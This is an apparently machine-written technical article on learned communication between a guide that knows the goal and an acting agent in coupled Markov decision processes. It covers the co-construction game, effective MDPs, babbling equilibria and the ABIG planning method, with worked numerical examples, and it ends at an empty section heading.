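# Learned communication between an informed guide and an uninformed acting agent in coupled Markov decision processes

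## The setting: one agent knows, the other acts

Learned communication between a guide and an acting agent is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from the consequences of their choices. The guide knows something that the task requires, such as the location of a target, but can only send messages. The acting agent can move or build but lacks that knowledge. The messages have no meaning at first, so the two agents have to develop a code while learning the task. Their decision problems are coupled because a message's effect depends on how the acting agent responds to it, and the best response depends on when the guide sends it. Researchers also call the guide an architect, sender, speaker, leader or expert, and the acting agent a builder, scout, receiver, listener or follower.

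*Learning to Guide and to Be Guided in the Architect-Builder Problem* (Barde, Karch and colleagues, 2021) contains the clearest formal statement of the problem. The idea came from an experiment with people, the co-construction game introduced in *Studying the Co-Construction of Interaction Protocols in Collaborative Tasks with Humans* (Vollmer, Grizou and colleagues, 2014).

### The co-construction game

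Two players sat in separate rooms and could neither see nor hear each other. The acting agent had 12 toy blocks in primary colours and knew only that the target was a flat structure that might not use them all. The guide had chosen the target from 20 pictures and watched the acting agent's table on live overhead video. The guide communicated through a box with ten buttons, each of which made one of ten arbitrary symbols appear on a screen in the other room. The researchers randomised the pairing of buttons and symbols, kept it fixed during a game, and did not tell the guide what the acting agent would see. The players had no practice session and saw no score. A game ended when the acting agent declared the structure finished.

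Vollmer and colleagues recruited 22 students and staff at Inria, a French computer science institute, and split them into 11 pairs. Seven pairs swapped roles and played again. The researchers dropped one round because the guide had changed the target midway, which left 17 rounds. Thirteen of these ended with the correct structure, although the participants had thought they would never succeed. Rounds lasted 18 minutes on average and ranged from 7 to 45 minutes.

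The researchers traced how the time was spent in one successful round. For four minutes the guide kept changing what the buttons were supposed to mean, and the acting agent's guesses did not match. The guide then pressed all the buttons at once, apparently to ask for a fresh start, and from then on used only two buttons, for yes and no. The acting agent did not fully understand them until minute 12. After that the work went smoothly, with the acting agent proposing a block or a position and the guide accepting or rejecting it. At minute 19 the guide pressed every button again, this time to signal that the structure was complete, and the acting agent understood.

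Other pairs converged on a similarly small vocabulary. Players considered meanings for colour, size, location and groups of blocks, but mostly came to agree on yes, no and "finished". They shared an average of 3.6 signals in successful rounds, against 1.3 in failed ones. Of the 14 rounds in which the acting agent settled on presenting one block at a time, 13 succeeded. All three rounds in which it kept presenting several at once failed. Orderly proposals may make signals easier to interpret, since a "yes" is clear when there is only one block on the table. But causation could also run the other way, because a player who has understood nothing has little basis for an orderly plan. With 11 pairs, some of them counted twice, the pilot cannot separate these explanations, and Vollmer and colleagues drew no firm conclusion. The pilot does show that people can solve the problem without a shared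 code or a score.

### The decision problem on a small grid

Researchers pose the same problem for artificial agents using the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026) uses the standard form, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition probabilities, also called the environment dynamics, give the chance P_E(s'|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s'. They depend only on the current state and action.

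In a simple example, an agent starts in a corner of a three-by-three grid, and a treasure lies in one of the other eight cells. The state consists of the positions of the agent and the treasure. Each action moves the agent one cell up, down, left or right unless a wall is in the way. The rewards are those that Tung, Kobus and colleagues (2021) used on a larger grid in *Effective Communications*: 10 for reaching the treasure, which ends the episode, and −1 for every other step.

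A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the treasure is in the opposite corner. The shortest path takes four moves and yields −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58. A six-move path yields 1.81.

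The agent now sees its own cell but not the treasure, which is equally likely to be in any of the other eight cells. Its best strategy is to visit a new cell with every move until it finds the treasure, which gives an average return of about 4.24. If it knew where the treasure was, it could always take the shortest path and would average about 7.62. A guide's messages could therefore add at most 3.38 to the average return.

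A gap of this kind appears to be necessary for communication to develop. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), researchers evolved controllers for small wheeled robots called e-pucks, which had to find food. When the robots were given the direction of the food, signalling disappeared. Without that information, they developed a signal that other robots used in two-thirds of the runs. In the remaining runs, the robots solved the task without a signal, so a gap in knowledge does not guarantee a code. A signal is useful only when one agent sends it and another responds to it.

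### What the acting agent may lack

"Uninformed" can mean that the acting agent does not see the state, does not know the goal, or does not know the dynamics. The guide needs to send different messages in each case, and papers combine the cases in different ways.

An agent that cannot see which cell it occupies has a partially observable problem. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the MDP as the simpler case in which the agent's observation reveals the environment's state. Tung and colleagues studied an extreme case, splitting a single-agent MDP into a guide, which sees both the robot and the treasure, and a scout, which sees only the communication channel's output. Without messages, the scout can only move at random. It also needs a new message at every step because it cannot otherwise tell that its position has changed.

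An agent may see its surroundings but not know its goal. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) placed a listener among three landmarks of different colours. The listener sees the landmarks but does not know which one to approach, while the speaker sees only the colour of the correct one. A single message could be enough here if the listener remembers it. *Learning to cooperate* (Kajić and colleagues, 2020) uses a grid task in which the sender emits one symbol at the start, and the symbol stays visible to the receiver for the rest of the episode. The sender does not see the receiver's position, so it could not give turn-by-turn directions in any case, whereas a guide that sees everything can either name the destination or dictate each move.

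*Over-communicate no more* (2022) varied how much of a maze the acting agent (the listener) could see. The guide (the speaker) always saw the whole maze and the goal. The listener either had no view of the maze and had to rely on messages alone, or had some view and could use it to choose some of its moves.

An agent that does not know the goal may still receive a reward. The listener in the task of Lowe and colleagues does not know the target, but its reward depends on its distance from the target, so over many episodes it can learn by trial and error which responses to a message bring more reward. The acting agent in the Architect-Builder Problem receives no reward and has no list of possible tasks. This makes its problem considerably harder, and it cannot use the usual reinforcement learning methods.

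*The dynamics.* An agent may not know what its own actions do. In the grid of Tung and colleagues, a move can end in a random neighbouring cell with some probability δ. An acting agent that sees the state can learn most of this by trying actions and watching the results, so it needs a guide less for the dynamics than for other missing information. In the Architect-Builder Problem, Barde and colleagues give the guide, rather than the acting agent, the dynamics P_E(s'|s,a) along with the reward function, on the grounds that people in the co-construction game already know how blocks behave. This greatly simplifies the guide's task, since it only has to learn how its partner responds.

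All of these versions assume that the two agents want the same outcome, or at least that the acting agent has no goal of its own. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption. In one of its tasks, the sender knows where a red and a green apple are, only the receiver can move, and each earns its reward from a different apple.

| Version | Who sees the state | Who knows the goal | Who has the dynamics at the start | Who receives reward |
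|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architect-Builder (Barde and colleagues) | Both | Guide | Guide | Guide only |
| Guide and scout (Tung and colleagues) | Guide | Guide | Neither | Both, the same reward |
| Speaker and listener (Lowe and colleagues) | Acting agent sees the landmarks; guide sees only the target's colour | Guide | Neither | Both, the same reward |
| Sender and receiver, one message (Kajić and colleagues) | Acting agent sees its own position; guide sees only the goal | Guide | Neither | Both, when the receiver arrives |
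| Sender and receiver with different interests (Lin and colleagues) | Guide sees everything; acting agent sees its own position | Each has its own; only the guide sees where the apples are | Neither | Each for a different apple |

### What "no prior meaning" rules out

In most of this research, the designers supply the channel and the set of symbols and leave the meanings open. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes the typical setup as a small vocabulary with no supervision of what the messages contain. This condition excludes a dictionary that both agents share from the start. Barde and colleagues also exclude a known list of possible meanings. Earlier work on brain-computer interfaces, in which a person controls a device through brain signals, used such a list. The device started with two possible meanings, "correct" and "wrong", and only had to learn which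 signals had which meaning, while the person's usage did not change. In the Architect-Builder Problem, there is no list, and the guide adjusts its usage to the acting agent's reactions.

Coordination is difficult because many codes are equally good. With four messages for the four moves on the small grid, there are 24 ways to give each move its own message, and the task gives no reason to prefer any of them. The philosopher David Lewis analysed this situation in 1969 as a signalling game, in which a convention of meaning solves a recurring coordination problem between a sender and a receiver. *The rise and evolution of a referential code* (2026) credits Brian Skyrms with showing in 2010 that such conventions can arise through evolution or reinforcement learning, without prior agreement. Lin and colleagues observed this arbitrariness when they trained a simulated professor to send a company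 a 0 or a 1 about each student. In some training runs 1 came to indicate a strong student, in others 0 did, and the company learned the matching interpretation each time.

By this standard, the human game was somewhat easier than its artificial counterpart. The buttons had no agreed meaning, but the players started with similar ideas about what a button might mean. In all 17 rounds, both players considered that some signals might mean yes and others no. A yes or no evaluates an action after it is taken, whereas the guide in the Architect-Builder Problem sends its message before the action, so the message works more like an instruction.

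### Demonstration, remote control and management

Several familiar ways of getting one agent to do what another wants fall outside this setting. A teacher who can perform the task may simply demonstrate it. In imitation learning the learner copies the demonstration, and in inverse reinforcement learning it infers the reward that the teacher was pursuing. Both require a teacher that can act in the environment, and the guide has no such actions available. (The acting agent in the method that Barde and colleagues propose does learn by imitation, but what it imitates is its own earlier behaviour under guidance.)

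In remote control, a fixed code maps the operator's signals to actions. A robot that always turns left on the signal for "left" has nothing to learn, and its operator faces an ordinary MDP in which the signals serve as actions. A guide and an acting agent may end up with a similar arrangement, but they have to learn their code first. Tung and colleagues point out that if the guide can reliably convey any message, the pair faces the original single-agent problem, so the best return in that problem is an upper limit for the pair. On the three-by-three grid, that limit is 7.62, the return of an agent that sees the treasure.

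Feudal reinforcement learning is a closer relative. In it, a manager decides what a worker is rewarded for, and the worker learns to pursue it. Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to a task similar to those above. Three agents have to cover three green landmarks and ignore three blue decoys, but they cannot see the colours. A fourth agent, which serves as the manager, sees the colours but cannot move. Barde and colleagues object that physically separate agents cannot intervene in each other's learning in this way. The objection has less force in a simulation, where the designer can connect one agent's output to another's reward. It matters more for a person and a robot arm, or for two robots from different makers, where the guide can change what its partner observes but has no access to the signal its partner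 learns from.

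## How each agent's decision problem follows from the other's policy

When the acting agent's policy is fixed, the guide faces an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) whose actions are its messages. When the guide's policy is fixed, the acting agent faces a different MDP, whose state includes the current message. Each is an effective MDP, meaning that the other agent's policy has become part of its transitions and rewards. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states the general result that if all agents but one follow fixed rules that depend only on the current state, the remaining agent faces an exact MDP, and solving it gives the best response to the others.

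### The guide's problem

In each step of the Architect-Builder Problem, the guide sees the state s and sends a message m. The acting agent sees both and takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s'. To plan, the guide needs the probability of each s' after each message. Barde and colleagues derive it in three lines:

P_A(s'|s,m) = Σ_a P(s',a|s,m)

= Σ_a P(a|s,m) P(s'|s,m,a)

= Σ_a π_B(a|s,m) P_E(s'|s,a)

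The top line adds up the actions that the acting agent might take, and the middle line splits each term into the chance of the action and the chance of its result. The bottom line rests on two assumptions. P(a|s,m) equals π_B(a|s,m) only if the acting agent has no memory, so that its choice depends on nothing but the current state and message. P(s'|s,m,a) equals P_E(s'|s,a) only if messages have no direct effect on the world. The same averaging gives the guide's expected reward:

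r_A(s,m) = Σ_a π_B(a|s,m) r(s,a)

In a small example, the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.9 if it goes right and 0.2 if it goes left. The acting agent goes right with probability 0.7 on message 1 and 0.4 on message 2. The chances of success are then

P_A(goal|message 1) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

P_A(goal|message 2) = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48

If reaching the goal earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the probabilities of reaching the goal are also the expected rewards, so the guide should send message 1. Standard MDP methods extend this to several steps. Suppose a failed attempt leaves the agent where it was, and the discount factor is 0.9. The value V of always sending message 1 then satisfies V = 0.69 + 0.9 × 0.31 × V, which gives V = 0.957. Always sending message 2 has value 0.902.

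Each message's chance of success is a weighted average of 0.9 and 0.2, so it cannot be higher than the best action's or lower than the worst action's. The acting agent's policy determines how much of that range the guide can use, which here is only 0.48 to 0.69. If the acting agent responded to both messages in the same way, the guide would have no influence.

Now suppose the acting agent goes through more training and its responses change. The world is the same as before, but the better message is now message 2:

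| Message | Chance of going right, before | Chance of success, before | Chance of going right, after | Chance of success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.2 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.9 | 0.83 |

### The acting agent's problem

The acting agent chooses its action after seeing both s and m, so its state is the pair (s,m). After an action, it needs to predict the next state of the world and the next message:

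P_B(s',m'|s,m,a) = P(s'|s,m,a) P(m'|s,m,a,s')

= P_E(s'|s,a) π_A(m'|s')

The first factor again relies on messages having no direct effect on the world. The second requires the guide's choice of message to depend only on the current state. In the example, suppose the guide sends message 1 from the starting cell with probability 0.75. An agent that goes right fails with probability 0.1, so it ends up back at the start with message 1 with probability 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, and with message 2 with probability 0.025.

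This formula holds for one goal at a time. Suppose two goals are equally likely, and the guide sends message 1 throughout an episode for one and message 2 throughout for the other. The acting agent should expect message 1 with probability 0.5 before hearing anything, and with certainty after hearing it once, even if the visible state has not changed. Adding the goal to the state restores the formula, but the acting agent cannot see the goal, so its problem becomes partially observable.

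The guide's problem changes in a similar way if the acting agent remembers past messages, because the agent's response then depends on more than s and m. According to Garrido-Merchán, the guide still faces an MDP if that memory is finite and the guide can see it, because the state can include it. If the guide cannot see the memory, its problem is partially observable too.

In *Pragmatic Communication for Remote Control of Finite-State Markov Processes*, Talli, Santi and colleagues (2024) analyze a case in which the guide always knows what the acting agent remembers. The guide sees the state of a process that the acting agent controls, and at each step it either transmits that state exactly or stays silent. The channel never loses a message. When the acting agent's policy is fixed, the guide faces an MDP whose state consists of the current state of the process, the last state the guide transmitted,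 and the time since that transmission.

### A slip in the published reward formula

The appendix of Barde and colleagues also gives a reward formula for the case in which the reward depends on the next state:

r_A(s,m,s') = Σ_a π_B(a|s,m) r(s,a,s')

This formula is wrong in general. The left-hand side is an expected reward given that the world has moved to s', and knowing the outcome changes the probability of each action. The weight should be P(a|s,m,s'), which Bayes' rule supplies:

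P(a|s,m,s') = π_B(a|s,m) P_E(s'|s,a) / P_A(s'|s,m)

In the original example, the acting agent goes right with probability 0.7 on message 1. If it has reached the goal, it probably went right, because going right reaches the goal much more often. The correct weight on "right" is then 0.7 × 0.9 / 0.69 = 0.913. After a failure, it is 0.7 × 0.1 / 0.31 = 0.226.

The two-argument formula r_A(s,m) still holds. Averaging the correct weights over the possible outcomes gives 0.69 × 0.913 + 0.31 × 0.226 = 0.7, which is the acting agent's original probability of going right. In general, multiplying the corrected formula by P_A(s'|s,m) cancels its denominator, and summing over s' gives Σ_a π_B(a|s,m) r(s,a), where r(s,a) is the average reward of action a over its possible outcomes.

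The slip is also harmless when the reward depends only on the states s and s'. Every action that leads from s to s' then earns the same reward, so any weights that sum to one give the right answer. This is the case in the experiments of Barde and colleagues, where the guide receives 1 when the structure is complete and 0 otherwise. The slip matters when the reward depends on the action and its outcome together. If the reward were 1 only when the agent reached the goal by going right, message 1 would be worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, but the appendix formula would give 0.69 × 0.7 = 0.483.

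### An acting agent that sees only messages

So far the acting agent has seen the state. The scout of Tung and colleagues does not see it, so any knowledge it has of its position must come from the messages. It can keep a belief b(s), the probability it assigns to each state, and update it by Bayes' rule when message m arrives:

b_new(s) = π_A(m|s) b(s) / Σ_x π_A(m|x) b(x)

Suppose the agent is equally likely to be in the west or east cell of a two-cell corridor. The guide sends message 1 with probability 0.9 when the agent is in the west cell and 0.2 when it is in the east cell. When the agent receives message 1, its belief that it is in the west cell rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) ≈ 0.82.

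The agent then tries to move east. The move works with probability 0.8 from the west cell, and an agent already in the east cell stays there. Before the next message, the probability that the agent is in the west cell is therefore 0.82 × 0.2 = 0.16. The guide now sends message 2, which has probability 0.1 when the agent is in the west cell and 0.8 when it is in the east cell. Although the agent cannot see the corridor, its belief that it is in the east cell rises from 0.84 to 0.98.

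The calculation depends on the guide's policy at every step. If the guide swapped its message probabilities between the two cells, the same opening message would lower the belief in the west cell to 0.18. The calculation also relies on the guide choosing messages based only on the current state. If the messages depended on the guide's past observations, the acting agent would have to estimate those observations too.

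The acting agent can learn from the guide's silence. Suppose a machine breaks down with probability 0.1 at each step, and the guide sends a signal only when that happens. After five silent steps, an acting agent that ignored the guide's policy would put the chance that the machine still works at 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, while one that used the policy would be certain that it works. Talli and colleagues include this implicit information in the acting agent's belief. Leaving it out makes the two policies easier to design, because the acting agent's belief no longer depends on the guide's policy, but they report that it significantly reduces performance.

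If each message names the best action, the acting agent can just obey and leave all reasoning about the state to the guide. Inferring the state with Bayes' rule becomes important when messages are ambiguous or describe the situation instead of naming an action.

### Why each agent's problem keeps changing

Each agent's effective MDP stays the same only while the other agent's policy is fixed. P_A depends on π_B and P_B on π_A, so each agent's learning changes the other's transitions, which is called non-stationarity. Garrido-Merchán points out that the result about fixed partners is exact, but its main condition fails whenever both agents learn at the same time. The usual convergence guarantees of single-agent reinforcement learning then do not apply.

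Old data can mislead an agent after the other agent's policy changes. Suppose the guide estimates each message's success rate from 400 trials, 300 from before the acting agent was retrained and 100 from after. For message 1, the expected average is 0.75 × 0.69 + 0.25 × 0.34 = 0.60. For message 2, it is 0.75 × 0.48 + 0.25 × 0.83 = 0.57. The guide would keep sending message 1 and succeed 34% of the time, although message 2 would now succeed 83% of the time. More data in the same proportions would only make the guide more confident that message 1 is better.

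One common remedy is to train the agents together. *Remote Action Generation* (Kobus and Gündüz, 2026) describes the usual version, in which training uses information from all the agents and their policies stay fixed afterwards. Barde and colleagues instead have the agents take turns learning, in periods called interaction frames, while the other agent's policy stays fixed. Each agent's problem is then stationary within a frame, though it may change in the next.

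### Why alternating improvement can stop at babbling

If agents that share a reward take turns adopting the best policy against the other's current one, their common return never falls. Work on language calls this procedure iterated best response, which *Regularized Conventions* (2023) describes as speakers and listeners alternately computing their best choices while the other side's policy stays fixed. However, the process can stop at a pair of policies that neither agent can improve on alone, even if they could do much better by changing together.

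The simplest example has two equally likely goals, two messages and two actions. The guide sees the goal, the acting agent sees only the message, and both earn 1 if the action matches the goal. With a working code, they always succeed. But if the guide sends messages at random, they contain no information about the goal, and the acting agent cannot earn more than 0.5 on average. It does equally well by ignoring the messages and always taking the same action. Once it does that, the guide's choice of message makes no difference, so the guide has no reason to start sending informative ones. This stable state is called babbling. *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (2024) calls the difficulty a "chicken-and-egg" issue and derives it from each agent's side.

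The guide has four deterministic policies, since it can assign either message to each goal, and the acting agent also has four. Of the 16 combinations, two always succeed, two always fail, and 12 succeed half the time. In eight of those, one agent could raise the success rate to 1 by changing its policy alone. In the other four, the guide always sends the same message and the acting agent always takes the same action, so neither can raise the success rate above 0.5 by changing its policy alone.

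How easily would a learning pair fall into this trap? Suppose the acting agent goes right with probability p₁ on message 1 and p₂ on message 2. If the guide chooses the better message for each goal, the pair succeeds with probability

0.5 + |p₁ − p₂| / 2

With the original values of 0.7 and 0.4, the probability of success is already 0.65. The acting agent's best response is then to go right on message 1 and left on message 2, which gives perfect success. Calculating best responses exactly can therefore turn any initial difference, however small, into a full code.

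Learning from samples is less reliable. If p₁ and p₂ differ by 0.01, it takes around 20,000 trials of each message for the difference to reach two standard errors. While the guide's messages remain random, the reward does not preserve that difference, and the acting agent's learning may well erase it.

A pair can also get stuck with a code that distinguishes only some of the goals. Suppose there are three equally likely goals, A, B and C, and three messages. The guide sends message 1 for A and B, and picks at random between messages 2 and 3 for C. The acting agent goes to A on message 1 and to C on either of the others, so it succeeds two-thirds of the time. The guide cannot help when the goal is B, because no message leads there. The acting agent gains nothing by going to B on message 1, because A is just as likely.

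Talli and colleagues prove that their alternating method reaches a point where neither agent can gain more than a small margin by changing only its own policy, but this point may be worse than the best joint solution. They also treat the pair as a single planner that chooses an action and a rule for when to transmit in every possible state. This method can come arbitrarily close to the best joint solution, but its computing time grows exponentially. In their simulations, the alternating method performed well when the acting agent had to control a process, but fell much further behind when the agent only had to estimate the current state, a task more like the two-goal game.

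The loss from babbling depends on how valuable the information is. *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (2021) gives an example in which signalling reduces the sender's reward, contrary to the assumption behind P_A. The sender has to convey one of two equally likely facts through its choice of action, and its three actions give rewards of 4, 3 and 0. The receiver gets a reward of ζ for a correct guess. If the sender babbles by always taking the action with reward 4, the receiver has to guess, and the expected total reward is 4 + ζ/2. If the sender uses the actions with rewards 4 and 3 to signal the two facts, the expected total is 3.5 + ζ. Babbling is therefore better when ζ is below 1. When ζ is 10, babbling gives 9 instead of 13.5, and the gap grows with ζ.

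### How many messages the pair needs

One message per action is always enough if the guide sees the state and the channel is reliable. Let the acting agent take action a₁ on message 1, action a₂ on message 2, and so on. Each sum over actions in P_A and r_A then has just one non-zero term:

P_A(s'|s,mᵢ) = P_E(s'|s,aᵢ)

r_A(s,mᵢ) = r(s,aᵢ)

The guide's effective MDP is now the original single-agent problem with different labels, and the acting agent does not need to see the state. An MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that picks a single action in each state, so the guide never has to convey a random mixture of actions.

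Fewer messages are enough if the acting agent sees the state and the same message can have different meanings in different places. In a maze with four possible moves but only two onward exits at every junction, two messages are enough, because message 1 can mean "north" at one junction and "west" at another. In general, each visible state has a smallest set of actions that includes a best action for every possible goal. The size of the largest of these sets is a sufficient number of messages.

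The treasure hunt on the three-by-three grid shows how the number of different messages needed depends on when the guide can speak. If the agent starts in the top left corner and the guide sends a message at every step, two are enough, one for "right" and one for "down", because those moves make up a shortest path to every treasure. An agent that could start in the centre would need four, because the treasure might be in any of the four adjacent cells.

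If the guide can send only one message, at the start, and the acting agent remembers it, three possible messages are enough to achieve the best average return of 7.62, even though there are eight treasure cells. The agent responds to one message by going right twice and then down twice, to another by going down twice and then right, and to the third by going right once and then down into the centre. Between them, these routes reach all eight cells as early as possible. Two possible messages would not be enough, because three of the cells are exactly two moves from the start and no shortest route passes through more than one of them. The number of messages needed depends on how many different behaviours the acting agent needs, which can be smaller than the number of goals.

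With a single fixed goal and a visible state, the acting agent needs no messages once it has learned the task. Its effective MDP makes this clear if it shares the guide's reward. The best value it can achieve from (s,m) is

V_B(s,m) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P_E(s'|s,a) Σ_m' π_A(m'|s') V_B(s',m') ]

The current message m does not appear on the right-hand side, so the best action depends only on s. An acting agent without a reward cannot solve this equation, but it can absorb the guide's policy by averaging over the messages it would have received:

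π(a|s) = Σ_m π_A(m|s) π_B(a|s,m)

In Barde and colleagues' method, the acting agent still depends on the guide's messages at the end of training. They suggest that the agent could become independent by learning a model of these messages, which would supply the missing π_A.

Kobus and Gündüz show how the need for communication can fall during learning. Their controller sees the reward, while one or more actors see the state and act without seeing the reward. An actor draws a list of candidate actions from its own policy, and the controller sends the index of the one to take. *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes* (2026) notes that any sample from the controller's policy is enough, so the controller doesn't have to communicate one specific action. The actor also trains on the actions it takes, so its candidates gradually resemble the controller's choices more closely.

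The number of bits needed per step is roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, which measures how badly the actor's policy predicts the controller's. If there are six actions and the actor considers them equally likely, specifying one takes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits. If the actor already gives the right action a probability of 0.9, specifying it takes only log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits.

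Across tasks that included the Atari game Breakout and simulated walking robots, the method used on average one-twelfth as much communication as sending the actions directly. In most tasks, the actor's own policy ended within a few percentage points of the controller's, and if that was good enough, the actor needed no further messages. The researchers designed this code and gave both sides a copy of the actor's policy, so the experiments measure how much information an actor needs but don't show whether two agents could develop the code on their own.

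Learned codes seem to work better with more distinct messages than the minimum. Barde and colleagues tested their method in BuildWorld, a small grid in which the acting agent has six actions for moving and gripping blocks. Six messages would be enough in principle, but they used 18 in most experiments. On a block-placing task, performance rose with the number of messages available. They suggest that a larger vocabulary lets the guide refer to the desired action more efficiently.

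A simple calculation supports this explanation. If each message initially triggers one of the six actions at random in a given state, the chance that every action has at least one message that triggers it is 1.5% with six messages and 78% with 18. Real networks' initial responses vary less than this, and Barde and colleagues found that untrained deterministic networks responded too similarly to different messages for the guide to steer them.

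Agents may not learn to communicate well even when they have enough messages. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) studies pairs of simulated robots that handle the same object when only one of them can see the target. A hand-designed sender with two bits, or four possible messages, performed better than a learned sender with the same number of bits. The channel was therefore large enough, and the learned sender fell short because the code was hard to learn.

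## How the guide models its partner and plans its messages

Once the guide can predict how the acting agent responds to messages, choosing them is an ordinary planning problem. Architect-Builder Iterated Guiding (ABIG), the method of Barde and colleagues, therefore starts each round of training with a modelling frame, a period of interaction in which the guide learns to predict its partner. In the guiding frame that follows, the guide uses those predictions to plan its messages, and the acting agent then learns from what it did under guidance.

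### Learning how the partner responds

During the modelling frame, the guide ignores the goal and chooses each message with equal probability. At each step it records the state, the message and the acting agent's action. Random messages give it data on every message, including those it would avoid if it were pursuing the goal. In the standard three-block version of BuildWorld, a frame has 300 episodes of up to 40 steps, so it yields up to 12,000 records, or about 670 for each of the 18 messages.

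The guide then fits a partner model π̂_B(a|s,m) by behavioural cloning, which means training a network to predict the recorded actions. The network takes the state and message as input and gives a probability for each of the six actions. Training minimises the average loss over the N records:

J = −(1/N) Σ log π̂_B(a|s,m)

If the acting agent went right in 70 of 100 records with the same state and message, the loss is lowest when the network gives "right" a probability of 0.7. The model therefore captures how random the responses are, as well as which action is most likely.

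Exact repetitions of this kind are rare because the agent and three blocks can be arranged on the grid in more than 700,000 ways, so the network has to generalise from similar situations. The guide sets aside 30% of the records to check its predictions and stops training when the predictions no longer improve. However, these records, like the rest, come from episodes with random messages, so they provide little information about states that the acting agent reaches only under good guidance, such as a nearly finished line of blocks.

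Because the acting agent changes between rounds, the guide discards its records and trains a new network in every round. Training ends with one last modelling frame. Barde and colleagues acknowledge that collecting so much new data each round is inefficient.

### Searching for the next message

The guide plans with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds a tree of possible futures by simulation. Each node is a state, and each branch is a message that the guide could send there. A simulation starts at the current state and chooses a message by the upper-confidence rule:

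m = argmax_m [ Q(s,m) + c √( ln N(s) / N(s,m) ) ]

Q(s,m) is the average return of earlier simulations that sent m from s, N(s,m) is the number of those simulations, and N(s) is the sum of N(s,m) over all messages. The second term is a bonus for messages the guide has rarely tried, and Barde and colleagues set c to √2. Untried messages take priority over those already tried.

The guide next samples an action from π̂_B(a|s,m) and a new state from the known dynamics P_E(s'|s,a). If the tree already contains that state under the chosen message, the simulation continues from there. Otherwise, the guide adds a new node. To estimate the node's value, it uses a hand-made heuristic for the return of an agent that acts optimally from that state, then halves the result because its partner may not be able to follow the optimal policy.

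Finally, the guide passes the result back along the path. If the new node is at depth l and has value v_l, the return for the node at depth k is

G_k = r_{k+1} + γ r_{k+2} + … + γ^(l−k−1) r_l + γ^(l−k) v_l

Here r_j must be the reward for arriving at depth j. The appendix defines it as the reward for leaving depth j, but under that definition the formula would omit the first reward and include one that the simulation has not reached. The guide includes each return in the corresponding average Q and starts the next simulation.

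In the experiments of *Learning to Guide and to Be Guided*, the guide adds 100 nodes to its tree before it sends each message and keeps the relevant part for the next step. A guiding frame of 300 full-length episodes thus requires 1.2 million new nodes. This planning takes up most of the computing time, which can reach 48 hours on one processor for a complete training run.

### A two-step search by hand

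As an example, a corridor has a start cell, a middle cell and a goal cell. Moves always work, and going left from the start leaves the agent where it is. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. According to the partner model, the acting agent goes right with probability 0.7 after message 1 and 0.4 after message 2. An optimal agent would earn 0.9 from the start and 1 from the middle. Halving these values gives the heuristic values, 0.45 and 0.5.

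Suppose the first simulation tries message 1 and samples the action "right", which leads to the middle. The guide adds a node with value 0.5 and passes back 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The second simulation tries message 2 and samples "left", so the agent stays at the start and the return is 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405.

The guide has now tried each message once, so both have the same bonus of √2 × √(ln 2) = 1.18, and it chooses message 1, which has the higher average. The sampled action is again "right", and the simulation reaches the existing middle node. The guide has not tried any message there, so it picks message 1. The next sampled action is also "right", which reaches the goal. The return is 1 at the middle node and 0.9 at the start, which raises the average for message 1 at the start to (0.45 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.675.

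For the fourth simulation, the scores at the start are

message 1: 0.675 + √2 × √(ln 3 / 2) = 1.72

message 2: 0.405 + √2 × √(ln 3 / 1) = 1.89

The guide therefore tries message 2 again, although its average is lower. This is useful during the search because a single unlucky sample could have made message 2 look bad. The bonus is less useful when the guide chooses which message to send. Barde and colleagues describe using the same rule for that choice, so if the search ended here, the bonus would make the guide send message 2 despite its lower average.

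The bonus also limits how far ahead the guide looks in BuildWorld. With 100 simulations divided among 18 messages, each message gets five or six trials and a bonus of about 1.3, while returns never exceed 1. The guide therefore spreads its simulations widely, and a new search tree rarely extends more than two messages ahead. Since tasks last up to 40 steps, the guide must rely on the heuristic to account for most of the later steps. ABIG thus depends on the designers' knowledge of what counts as good progress, as well as on the reward function and the dynamics.

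### What the guide gains from knowing the dynamics

The partner model does not depend on the reward, so the guide can use it with P_E to plan for a new goal without relearning anything about its partner.

A guide without P_E could learn P_A directly by recording which state follows each message, even without seeing the partner's actions. But these records depend on both the dynamics and the partner's responses, so they go out of date whenever the partner learns. Learning P_E and π_B separately avoids part of this problem, because the guide can combine data on the dynamics from every frame and relearn only the partner's responses.

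Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts*, studied this division for agents that all act in the same environment. Each agent learns one model of the dynamics and one of each partner. With a single partner, a simulation of k steps and rewards of at most r_max, the model errors contribute the following to the bound on the error in predicted return:

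2 r_max [ k ε_dynamics + (k + 1) ε_partner ]

With k = 5, rewards of at most 1 and both errors at 0.02, this comes to 0.44. Their method uses a less accurate partner model for fewer steps and asks the real partner for its actions in the remaining steps. It needed less data than the methods they compared it with, in both cooperative and competitive tasks. A guide would find the dynamics harder to learn than these agents do, because it cannot try an action itself and learns only about the actions its partner takes.

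### The cost of a wrong partner model

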